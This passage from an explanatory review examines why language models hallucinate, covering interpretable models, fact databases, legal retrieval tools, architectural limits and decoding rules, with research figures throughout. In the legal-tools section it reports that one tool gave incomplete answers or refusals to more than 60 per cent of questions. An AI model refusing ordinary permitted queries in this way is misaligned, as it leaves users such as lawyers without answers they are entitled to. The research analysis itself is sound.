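Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained the kind of matched models that the opacity argument needs. Their technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, compares two types of language model, each trained with and without the concept module, across three orders of magnitude of computing power. Adding the module made prediction slightly worse, and the difference did not grow with scale. But prediction loss does not measure how often a model hallucinates, and the seven benchmarks used to compare the finished base model with others cover common sense, science, mathematics and general knowledge.

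MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in many subjects. Steerling scored 46.4 per cent on it. Of two opaque models, Llama 2 7B scored about the same, at 45.9 per cent, and Llama 3 8B scored much higher, at 65.4 per cent. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of readability, because Llama 3 used about 16 times as much computing power in training. MMLU also does not measure hallucination directly, because it supplies the possible answers.

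Steerling's own training history is more informative. Its MMLU score peaked around the middle of pretraining and then fell by roughly a quarter, while the share of its predictions that came from concepts rose. Steerling learns by filling in hidden words, and Madsen and colleagues attributed the fall to hiding so many words late in training that little context remained. Further training on different data, with the proportion of hidden words spread more evenly, raised the score from about 30 to 46.4 per cent, but the share of predictions that came from concepts barely changed, from 85.1 to 87.6 per cent.

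They tested this explanation by training two versions of the model from the same checkpoint. Ten billion tokens of training with an even mix of hiding rates raised the score to 41.6 per cent, while the same amount with most words hidden left it at 28 per cent. The model's accuracy therefore varied a lot while its readability stayed about the same.

The episode is also relevant to the repair reading, in which opacity makes faults harder for developers to fix. Steerling's developers had an unusually good view of their model's internal concepts, but they found this fault by comparing benchmark scores with the training schedule. They discovered that they had included too little mathematics and code only at the end of pretraining, when the model did badly on tests of both. The concept measurements did help them notice a separate problem, that supplied and discovered concepts had begun to overlap.

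The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask both models in each of Guide Labs' pairs several thousand factual questions, allow them to abstain, and count the false answers. If the readable models gave far fewer false answers, that would be the best evidence yet for the opacity argument. The results on prediction loss give no particular reason to expect this result.

### Giving a model a record to consult

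The storage reading makes a different prediction, that an external store should reduce hallucination even if the network itself remains opaque.

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tested this by training small models to look facts up. They first used other language models to extract facts from Wikipedia into a database of 54.6 million entries, each with an entity, a relation and a value. An entry might contain Napoleon, "birth date" and 15 August 1769. They then inserted the matching look-ups into the training text so that the models would learn to write a query whenever they needed such a fact.

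The important change was to the training objective. An ordinary model is trained to predict every token, including "1769". Zhao and colleagues excluded the values returned by the database from this objective, which removed most of the training pressure to memorise them. When the trained model writes a query, the software finds the closest match in the database and inserts its value, and the model then continues the text.

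They compared each model with an ordinary one of the same size and architecture, trained on the same Wikipedia text without look-ups. The models wrote short biographies, and a metric called FActScore measured the percentage of individual claims that a trusted source supported. A separate test, T-REx, asked them to complete factual statements. These are the results for the models with 382 million parameters:

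| Model | Supported claims in biographies | Statements completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Look-up model with its database | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| Look-up model without its database | 12.8% | 38.5% |

The database more than doubled the share of supported claims, bringing this small model close to the 34.0 per cent of Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times larger. The database contained no facts from outside the training text, and each ordinary model had gone through the same Wikipedia articles eight times, so the difference was in how the systems stored and retrieved the facts. This is good evidence for the storage reading, and for Marcus's view that a lack of proper records contributes to hallucination. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* had also suggested that a fact database could help, even one built entirely from the training data.

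The last row of the table helps separate the effect of readability from that of access. When Zhao and colleagues switched the database off, the network kept the same weights, so it was as opaque as before, and people could still read the database. But the model could no longer use it, and its score fell from 31.9 to 12.8 per cent. The gain therefore came from the model's access to the facts, not from people's ability to read them.

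Readability also makes such a system easier to edit and debug. Zhao and colleagues made a model forget facts about invented authors by deleting entries, without damaging its other abilities, whereas earlier methods that retrained the weights also tended to erase related knowledge. They note that errors from a faulty entry or a bad match are easy to trace. A developer could presumably correct a wrong birth date by editing one row. This supports the repair reading, at least for facts that somebody has put in a table.

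But about two-thirds of the claims in the look-up model's biographies still lacked support. The database contained mistakes, the software sometimes matched a query to the wrong entry, and the model wrote many words without looking anything up. These models are also very small. The largest current models already store nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, so a database of such facts might help them mainly with recall.

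### Retrieval in legal research

Most commercial systems give a model access to documents instead of a table of facts. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software searches a collection for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. Zhao and colleagues compared retrieval of four Wikipedia articles with database look-ups, using a small GPT-2 model. Retrieval gave better results for completing statements (75.8 against 58.7 per cent) but slightly worse ones for biographies (20.1 against 23.9 per cent). Small models often made poor use of the articles, and irrelevant material could distract them.

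Hallucination is a particular concern for lawyers because courts have sanctioned some of them for citing cases that a chatbot invented. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three legal research tools that use retrieval, along with GPT-4 without documents. They wrote or collected 202 questions, registered them publicly before the main tests, and checked every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it.

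All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, but hallucinations were still common. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about a third. Ask Practical Law AI also gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to more than 60 per cent of the questions. When it or Westlaw's tool did answer, the answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The tests took place between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis has since released a new version of its tool, so these rates are now out of date.

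The comparison with GPT-4 is only roughly matched, because the companies also added their own instructions and processing steps and did not publish the details. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, which would make it the same kind of opaque network with documents added.

Each tool listed the documents it had retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare those documents with the answers and work out what had probably gone wrong. The figures give the share of each tool's hallucinations that each cause contributed to. Some hallucinations had more than one cause.

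| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to find the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Used a source that did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoned wrongly or misstated a fact | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreed with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A failed search can lead to a false answer. When asked about a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI attributed to him a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, probably because the names were similar. The link to the case worked, but another judge had written the opinion. The tool had access to a legal database, but no document it retrieved showed that Wilgarten did not exist.

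Other errors occurred even though the right text was available, and these were largely faithfulness errors. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property rights in the online game *Second Life*, but the passage it cited described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game. Ask Practical Law AI stated that American courts still applied the "undue burden" standard to abortion laws, although one article it cited had "After the Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

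The visible lists made these mistakes easier to diagnose, though they did not prevent them. Magesh and colleagues write that it is hard to establish conclusively why a language model hallucinates on one question and not another. For the retrieval tools, they could see that Lexis+ AI had more trouble finding the right sources and Westlaw had more trouble interpreting them. Better search would help more with finding sources, and a better model or a check on its conclusions would help more with interpreting them.

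Westlaw's tool also sometimes repeated a legal rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after the model had written its answer and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as no longer good law. In one answer, the rule came from a Missouri decision that the state's supreme court had since overruled on that point. The missing citation made the mistake harder for a lawyer to notice, though it did not make the rule any less valid.

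## Errors that come from particular architectural choices

Supplying the right documents helps only if the network can find and combine the relevant passages, which depends partly on its design. Kalai and colleagues therefore list "poor models" as a cause of error alongside missing facts. An architecture may be unable to represent the right answers, or it may be able to but seldom do so after training.

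### A window of two words

A trigram model has to treat the unfinished sentences "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" alike, because both end in "out of". The correct endings are "her mind" and "his mind", respectively. If the model gives "her mind" probability q and "his mind" probability 1 − q, it errs with probability 1 − q after the first sentence and q after the second. When the sentences are equally common, its average error rate is 1/2 whatever the value of q.

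Kalai and colleagues derive this from a theorem about prompts with C possible answers, exactly one of them correct, and no option to abstain:

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·opt

opt is the lowest error rate that any model of the given type can achieve on the is-it-valid problem. A trigram model gives "her mind" the same probability after both sentences, so it misclassifies two of the four combinations of sentence and ending. With C = 2 and opt = 1/2, its error rate is at least 1/2.

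More training text can't lower this limit. A wider window can, but it would have to cover eight words to reach "She" or "He", and the amount of text the model needs grows exponentially with the width of the window. Transformers avoid the problem because attention can use the pronoun directly. A trigram model is much easier to interpret than a transformer because, like the bigram model of birthplaces, it is only a table of counts, but on these sentences it has to make errors that a transformer can avoid.

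### Remembering a single bit

Attention can reach any earlier token in the prompt, but it sometimes draws on the wrong one. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) isolated this fault with a simple task. The input is a series of instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. "Write" stores the digit, "ignore" leaves the stored digit unchanged, and after "read" the model has to output the stored digit. For example, the answer after "write 1, ignore 0, write 0, ignore 1, read" is 0.

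They trained transformers on sequences of 512 symbols in which about 80 per cent of the instructions were "ignore". The networks appeared to learn the task perfectly. But they made occasional errors, in no obvious pattern, when the proportion of "ignore" fell to 10 per cent or rose to 98 per cent, which can put hundreds of symbols between a "read" and the last "write". Error rates varied between networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, and even between points in a single training run. The researchers also tested an LSTM, an older *recurrent* architecture that processes one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. It made no errors in any of 100 runs, after a twentieth as much training as the transformers.

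The errors arise partly because attention takes a weighted average. The network scores every earlier position, and each position's weight is e to the power of its score, divided by the sum of these values for all positions. If the correct position scores 5 points higher than every other, it gets 94 per cent of the weight among 10 positions but only 13 per cent among 1,000. Forcing attention to concentrate on one position creates a different fault, because it may concentrate on the wrong one. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) offers a theoretical reason, which is that idealised transformers that calculate with fixed precision can't pick out the most recent of several writes. However, Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer with two layers can represent their task, so the necessary weights existed but training usually didn't find them.

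Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers, many of them in search of a fix. Adding the unusual sequences to the training data worked best and left no detectable errors in 6 of 25 runs. Larger networks and more ordinary data helped far less. Penalising diffuse attention reduced errors about tenfold.

A later fix changes the architecture. Transformers need a *position encoding* to represent the order of tokens, and the standard one depends only on the distance between two tokens. *PaTH Attention* (2025) introduces one that also depends on the tokens in between. In one-layer networks of the same size, it reduced the error rate from 6.9 per cent to zero on ordinary sequences, and from 40.3 to 0.0001 per cent on sequences that were 98 per cent "ignore". This is strong evidence that architecture causes the errors, since the networks otherwise matched and the new encoding is no easier to interpret.

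It is less clear how much this fault contributes to hallucination in chatbots. Liu and colleagues hypothesise that it accounts for some faithfulness errors. In support, they found that language models with around 10 billion parameters also made rare errors on flip-flop tasks written in ordinary language, and made more of them as the sequences got longer.

Position encoding also affects how well a model retrieves information from ordinary prompts. *PaTH Attention* reports a test in which language models with 760 million parameters looked up entries in a phone book of about 4,000 tokens. Models scored 15.6 with the standard encoding and 20.8 with the paper's new encoding. Adding a mechanism that discounts older tokens to the new encoding raised the score to 93.8. Copying the wrong number from a phone book in the prompt is a faithfulness error, so design can greatly affect such errors, at least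 in small models.

### Combining two facts

Some questions require two look-ups. To name Jacob's grandfather from the genealogy in Matthew's gospel, a reader has to find that Jacob's father was Isaac and then that Isaac's father was Abraham. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou call this function composition in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024), because it applies one function to the output of another. They prove that a single transformer layer can't compose functions reliably when the list of people is long enough.

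The proof involves three people. Grace has a list of the younger generation's fathers, Faye has a list of those fathers' fathers, and Xavier has only the question about Jacob. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but can't talk to each other. Grace can just send "Isaac". Faye doesn't know that the answer depends on Isaac, so her message has to convey her whole list. If each of n people could have any of n fathers, there are nⁿ possible lists, and a message that distinguishes them all takes n log₂ n bits. With fewer bits, at least two lists produce the same message, and Xavier can't tell which one Faye has.

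Faye's message corresponds to what an attention layer can extract from her half of the prompt. Each of the layer's H heads computes its own weighted average. The tokens that state Faye's facts contribute d numbers to a head's weighted sum and one number to its total weight. Each number has p bits, so the message has H(d + 1)p bits in total. If n log₂ n exceeds this total by R bits, the layer's probability of error, averaged over random lists, is at least R/(3n log₂ n).

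For 1,000 people, n log₂ n is about 9,966 bits. A layer with 8 heads, d = 64 and 16-bit numbers can pass on at most 8,320 bits, so it must err at least 5.5 per cent of the time. With 96 heads and d = 128, the limit applies only to lists of more than about 14,000 people.

More importantly, the proof covers only one layer, whereas large language models have dozens. A second layer can look up Isaac's father after the first has found Isaac. Peng and colleagues prove further limits for transformers with many layers, but these rest on conjectures in complexity theory and apply only above some unknown problem size.

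*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves, without relying on the conjectures, that L layers can't carry out a certain chain of L compositions if Hdp is at most n raised to the power 2^(−4L). For two layers, the exponent is 1/256. If Hdp is 100,000, the proof applies only if n is at least 10^1,280, which is far longer than any possible prompt.

State space models, a modern recurrent architecture, have a one-layer limit very similar to that of attention. Zubić, Soldá and colleagues (2024) prove it in *Limits of Deep Learning*, with (d² + d)p bits in place of H(d + 1)p.

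Peng and colleagues also collected chatbot mistakes in January 2024. In one prompt, Jan's birthday was one year after Nancy's, and Nancy was seven years older than John. GPT-4 and Google's Bard both answered that Jan and John are eight years apart, but the correct difference is six. This prompt contains only two facts, so a theorem about long lists can't explain the error.

Experiments give better evidence that the weakness exists in practice. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave the birth years of three people and identified, for each of three others, which of the first three was born in the same year. The model then had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing scores 33.3 per cent. Transformers scored about 50 per cent, but most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of background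 text came first. Linear models, which are close relatives of recurrent networks, did no better than guessing, and hybrid designs weren't reliable either.

Larger models do better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died, and allowed no written reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of the two-step questions and 34 per cent of the three-step questions correctly, compared with 31 and 7 per cent for the older Claude Opus 4. These questions used facts that the models already knew, so the scores aren't comparable with those from the birth-year test. But they show that a large language model can learn to combine two facts without writing down the first.

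Whether a model can combine two facts depends on more than its architecture. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), studies of networks' internals have found that a model often retrieves the item that links the two facts but doesn't use it in later layers.

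Step-by-step reasoning removes much of the difficulty. Once the model has written "Jacob's father was Isaac", the name is in the text, and the rest of the question needs only one look-up. In terms of the proof, Faye now knows which name to look for. But Peng and colleagues show that for long chains of compositions, a single layer may need a number of written steps that grows in proportion to √(n/(Hdp)).

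### Letters hidden inside tokens

Another design choice is the set of tokens, which developers fix before training. DeepSeek's software splits the word DEEPSEEK into D, EEP, SEE and K, and the network receives only the numbers that stand for these tokens, not their letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds the word contains, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Other chatbots did no better, with some answers as high as 6 and 7.

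DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, gets the count right by spelling out the word and checking each letter. DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model as V3, so the two share an architecture and a set of tokens, and the difference in their answers comes from post-training. Tokenisation explains why the question is hard for V3, but not why V3 gave a false number when it could have spelled out the word or abstained. Kalai and colleagues add that such questions may be rare in training text, though they think R1's success makes this a smaller factor.

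Other choices about how to present the input have similar effects. *HalluWorld* (2026) gave models the same simulated environments in different text formats, one of which was a grid. In either format, strong models could nearly always tell whether an object was present. With the grid, though, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero on questions that involved rotating the scene. When counting objects in a grid, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini remained close to 100 per cent accurate, while GPT models that did not reason first fell to between 13 and 25 per cent. As with spelling, the format made some questions harder, but training determined which models could still answer them.

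### Limited storage and shared neurons

The number of parameters limits how much a network can store. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated this capacity at about two bits per parameter, and *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) reports a similar figure for small transformers that memorised random strings. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's 600 billion parameters could hold 1.2 trillion bits. Specifying one of 365 dates takes about 8.5 bits, so the network would have room for more than 100 billion birthdays.

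This makes it unlikely that the model lacks Kalai's birthday simply because it is too small. But Guo and Li argue that the memory available for any one kind of fact is much smaller than the total. Arbitrary facts compete for space with grammar and reasoning, which do more to reduce the training loss. When Guo and Li added a small number of parameters to a Qwen model and trained them on book numbers and random ID numbers, the added parameters stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits each.

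They then ask what a model should do when it doesn't have enough memory. In their setting, the model has been trained on every true fact, its data contain no errors, and it only has to say how confident it is that a given statement is one of those facts. One might expect it to forget some facts or to give middling confidence to many. Guo and Li prove that neither is the best use of limited memory under the usual training loss. The best strategy gives every true fact the same high confidence, and gives exactly that confidence to a fraction q of the false statements as well, where

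memory per fact = log₂(1/q) bits

With 2 bits per fact, a quarter of false statements pass as true, compared with one in 1,024 at 10 bits. Each birthday has 364 false alternatives, so even 10 bits would leave about one convincing false date for every three people. No confidence threshold can filter these out, because they have the same score as the true dates. The formula is exact only in the limit as the share of plausible statements that are true approaches zero.

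To test the prediction, the researchers trained a two-layer transformer with 15,145 parameters to recognise the same number of random strings. The network assigned some unlisted strings the same high confidence as listed ones. Judged by how well it separated the two groups, it stored about 12 per cent more information than the theoretical minimum for its level of error.

The singleton theorem concerns facts that are missing from the data. This result adds a separate cause of error that operates even when no facts are missing. But it is about judging statements, so it doesn't predict how often a chatbot will write false ones. This result also applies to Bloom filters, a data structure from 1970 that programs use to check whether an item belongs to a set. A programmer can follow every step a Bloom filter takes, yet it still accepts some items that nobody added to the set.

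Networks may save space by having features share neurons, which is called superposition. Amodei blamed this sharing for making networks hard to read. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that it also makes features interfere with one another. Suppose two neurons represent five features as five evenly spaced directions in a plane. Activating one feature at full strength also gives each of its two neighbours a reading of 0.31, which is low enough for the network to discard. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are active, that feature gets a reading of 0.62. Networks can limit this interference by overlapping features that rarely occur together.

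Superposition makes models opaque, but the evidence that it also causes hallucination is weak. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and says that some architectures permit it and others could discourage it. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that interference between features can help, because features that tend to occur together can reinforce each other.

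The idea that interference causes false statements remains a conjecture. The nearest evidence is the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues in which learning about invented places such as Bergadena damaged a model's memory of real ones. That damage happened when training changed the weights, not when features interfered with each other while the model answered a question.

### Attention compared with recurrence

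*Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024) compared attention-based, recurrent and hybrid models, ranging from under 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on 20 tasks. No family hallucinated more than the others overall, so the LSTM's perfect performance on the flip-flop task does not show that recurrent models hallucinate less in general. However, the families' scores differed clearly on two tasks, PopQA and MemoTrap. PopQA consists of questions about little-known facts. In MemoTrap, the model is told to complete a familiar proverb with an unfamiliar ending, which tests whether it follows the prompt or repeats what it has memorised. Higher scores are better on both.

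| Task | Attention only | Recurrent or hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Falcon 17.5 | FalconMamba 0.7 |
| PopQA | Mixtral 31.9 | Jamba 0.4 |
| PopQA | Gemma 2B 14.6 | RecurrentGemma 2B 7.6 |
| MemoTrap | Falcon 38.9 | FalconMamba 58.8 |
| MemoTrap | Gemma 2 2B 42.7 | RecurrentGemma 2B 53.7 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that recurrent models memorise less and rely more on the prompt, but the paired models also differed in training. The near-zero PopQA scores are also suspicious, because FalconMamba averaged 39.9 on the four question-answering tasks that include PopQA, compared with 33.0 for Falcon. PopQA gives credit only for an exact match, so answer format may explain part of the gap.

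They therefore ran a controlled test on Llama 3 8B, replacing a quarter or half of its attention layers with recurrent Mamba layers and training the new layers. For comparison, they reset the same share of attention layers to random values and retrained those in the same way. They then fine-tuned all the models on the same instructions.

| Change to Llama 3 8B | Factuality | Faithfulness | Faithfulness after instruction tuning |
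|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of attention layers reset | 43.2 | 31.4 | 35.7 |
| 25% replaced with recurrent layers | 42.9 | 35.7 | 35.9 |
| 50% of attention layers reset | 39.0 | 30.3 | 34.8 |
| 50% replaced with recurrent layers | 39.1 | 34.3 | 34.5 |

Before instruction tuning, recurrent layers made the model more faithful to its prompt, as Huang and colleagues had expected. After tuning, this difference almost disappeared. Factuality hardly differed before or after tuning. These results are averages over many tasks, so they could hide a difference on rare facts. Still, they suggest that the choice between attention and recurrence matters much less in a finished assistant than the PopQA scores imply.

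In the more recent *HalluWorld* tests, the main difference was between models that reason before answering, which erred on 5.0 to 8.1 per cent of questions, and GPT-4o and most open-weight models, which erred on 12.6 to 15.4 per cent. The two groups differ in many other ways, but the pattern fits what happened with DeepSeek-R1. Architecture makes some errors likely, particularly when a model has to find, combine or count items in its prompt, and training can often prevent them. Architecture has less to do with factual errors such as a wrong birthday, because no position encoding or set of tokens can supply a date missing from the training text.

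### Architectural faults that people can read

Researchers understand some architectural faults in detail, but that understanding has not by itself removed them. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) describes an attention head that has learned the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The head relates words in pairs, so the link between "keep" and "in" also makes wrong completions more likely, such as "keep the deadline in bay". As a remedy, the paper proposes a new form of attention that relates three words at a time.

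In the flip-flop experiments, penalising diffuse attention made the networks both more accurate and easier to read. In one penalised network, a head matched the ideal solution exactly. Both improvements came from a change in the weights, so they don't show that opacity caused the errors. Some penalised networks still made errors, and Liu and colleagues could see one of these errors in a plot, where attention had settled on an early "write" instead of the latest one.

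The researchers couldn't test whether the same fault causes hallucinations in full-size language models, partly because they couldn't trace the algorithms inside such opaque models and partly because they didn't control the training data. Better tools for reading networks might show how many faithfulness errors come from misplaced attention, and so whether a new position encoding would be worth the cost of retraining. If so, that would support the repair reading of the opacity argument.

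## Choosing words one at a time

Unlike the architecture, the decoding rule that picks each token is a few lines of readable code. Developers can replace it without changing the model's weights, so researchers can easily check how many false statements come from the rule.

### Greedy choice, temperature and nucleus sampling

Greedy choice means always taking the most probable token. When the software samples instead, temperature enters through the formula that turns the network's score zᵢ for each possible token i into a probability, which *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) sets out:

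pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Here τ is the temperature. At τ = 1, the software uses the network's probabilities unchanged. At τ = 0.5, it squares them and rescales the results to sum to 1, which favours the tokens that were already more probable. As τ approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy choice.

Text made only of the most likely words tends to be bland or repeat itself in loops. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced nucleus sampling to avoid this. The method keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, then samples only from those.

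Suppose a network has to complete "The capital of Australia is". In one case, it gives Canberra a probability of 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1. In the other, it gives Sydney 0.6 and Canberra 0.3. A temperature of 0.5 squares the first set of probabilities to 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. These sum to 0.46, so the software draws Canberra 0.36/0.46 = 78 per cent of the time.

| Decoding rule | False answers if Canberra leads | False answers if Sydney leads |
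|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 40% | 70% |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.8 | 33% | 67% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 22% | 80% |
| Greedy choice | 0% | 100% |

A lower temperature makes the network's most probable answer more common, whether it is true or false. On a test where that answer is true for half the questions and false for the other half, the error rate would be 55 per cent at temperature 1 and 50 per cent under greedy decoding.

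### Changing only the decoding rule

Sampling added many factual errors in older base models. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) had five models continue sentences on topics covered by Wikipedia, then measured the share of names, dates and similar details that did not appear in the relevant article. In the largest model, with 530 billion parameters, the share was 33.3 per cent under nucleus sampling and 20.9 per cent under greedy choice. In the smallest, with 126 million, the shares were 63.7 and 48.6 per cent. The measure is rough, because a true detail missing from the article counts as an error.

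Even with no randomness, therefore, about a fifth of the details from the largest model were unsupported. Some were mix-ups, such as crediting Gayle Forman with the novel behind the film *The Best of Me*. The novel is by Nicholas Sparks, who writes similar books. Others were inventions, such as the claim that the actor Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister.

Lee and colleagues suspected that randomness does most harm late in a sentence. "Samuel Witwer's father is" can still end truthfully, but few of the possible next words are true. They made the nucleus threshold shrink as each sentence went on:

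pₜ = max(ω, p·λ^(t−1))

where t is the token's position in the sentence. With p = λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the threshold is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.3 from the twelfth onwards. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this reduced errors from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent, close to the 39.9 per cent of greedy choice and with much less repetition. They then trained the model further on Wikipedia, putting the article's title before every sentence and counting only the second half of each sentence in the training objective. Errors fell to 23.6 per cent under the same decoding rule, so training helped more than any choice of decoding had.

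Other rules use more than the network's final probabilities. DoLa, a method from 2023, compares a late layer's predictions with an earlier layer's and favours tokens whose probability rises between the two. *A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2024) describes DoLa as amplifying factual knowledge. Like steering, DoLa adds no facts to the weights, so it could help only when the model fails to recall a fact it already stores.

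In recent models, temperature matters much less. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures 0 and 1 in four open models on 1,094 questions about rare knowledge. The share of questions with complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point in every model. For Qwen3.6-35B, it was about 16 per cent at both temperatures. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that, on questions about long documents, changing a model's temperature rarely changed its accuracy by more than 3 percentage points, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70. Temperature 0 gave the highest accuracy in only 60 per cent of the set-ups.

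*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) shows that a model's answers can change without its accuracy changing. On forecasting questions, a model's accuracy stayed near 37 per cent at temperatures up to about 1.6. Agreement between its repeated answers fell from 66 to 30 per cent over the full range, from 0.2 to 2.0. Up to about 1.6, then, more randomness replaced some wrong answers with other wrong answers.

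*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) seems to contradict this. Accuracy fell in every model as the temperature rose, and some small models lost more than 60 per cent of it. But the test included only questions that the model had already answered correctly, as in the Canberra column of the table, so accuracy had little room to rise. Small models do seem more sensitive to temperature. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models' results hardly changed between temperatures 0 and 1, but the similarity of Falcon-7B's answers to the correct ones fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset.

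Confident errors are the clearest evidence that randomness is not the main cause. When Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 as the maker of a Volvo bus, greedy choice would have produced that error every time. Simhi and colleagues found that between 9 and 43 per cent of hallucinations about facts that a model had learned were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. They also found that the same false answers recurred across different settings, which would not happen if they were random slips. Under greedy choice, DeepSeek-V3 would presumably have given Kalai the same wrong birthday three times instead of three different ones.

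### Committing to a wrong first word

Writing one token at a time could cause errors even without randomness, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* with 1,500 yes-or-no questions about whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities.

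When asked yes-or-no questions such as whether a number is prime, GPT-4 and the ChatGPT model of the time began more than 95 per cent of their answers with "Yes" or "No". A transformer can't reliably settle such questions in the computation behind a single token, so the first word was often a guess, and the explanation that followed had to fit it. GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime and added the false claim that 13 × 745 = 9677. When asked in a new conversation whether 9677 is divisible by 13, it answered no.

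GPT-4 got 83.4 per cent of the questions wrong with greedy decoding and 81.7 per cent at temperature 0.9. It rejected 87 per cent of its own false justifications when shown them separately, and ChatGPT rejected 67 per cent. Zhang and colleagues call these errors snowballed hallucinations. The recognition figures may be somewhat too high, because "no" was the correct answer to every check in the prime-number task, so a model that tended to answer "no" would also have done well.

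The researchers then added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, and GPT-4's error rate fell from 83.4 to 3.9 per cent. The network had the same weights and was as opaque as before, but it now worked through some of the steps before giving an answer. Some snowballing remained, as GPT-4 could separately identify about 95 per cent of the mistakes in the few answers that were still wrong.

In longer texts, one error has more chances to lead to others. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how much more likely an unsupported claim was after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. The ratio rose from 1.08 in a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 1.71 in one with 8 billion. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable, but this depends on measuring the *relative* rise in errors. In biographies written by the 32-billion-parameter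 version, the estimated error rate began at 13.8 per cent and rose by 230 per cent, to about 45 per cent. The smallest version's rate began at 97 per cent, so it could hardly rise.

Chakrabarti also changed the decoding, and later unsupported claims fell by 35 to 74 per cent. The method compared each candidate token's probability with the one a stronger model assigned, and made tokens less likely where the two models disagreed unusually strongly. The improvement therefore relied on information from another network. Better choices were available at those points, but the first model may not have been able to find them alone. This makes the result weaker evidence that decoding is a major cause of hallucination than the size of the drop suggests.

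Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, which removes the pressure to start with "Yes" or "No". A model can still commit too early within its reasoning. In an example from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), gpt-oss-20b suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented details to support the date. *TuringSpace* (2026) found the same pattern when recent reasoning models failed at visual puzzles. They usually misread the screen in the first steps, and more than four-fifths of the reasoning built on that misreading.

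### LeCun's argument that errors compound

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and former chief AI scientist at Meta, has a more general argument against writing one token at a time. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he explains hallucination by saying that every new token has some chance of taking the model outside the set of reasonable answers. If that chance is e for each token, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

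P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. At 10,000 tokens it is less than one in 20,000. In his slides for a September 2025 seminar, LeCun still described the problem as unfixable without a major redesign, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

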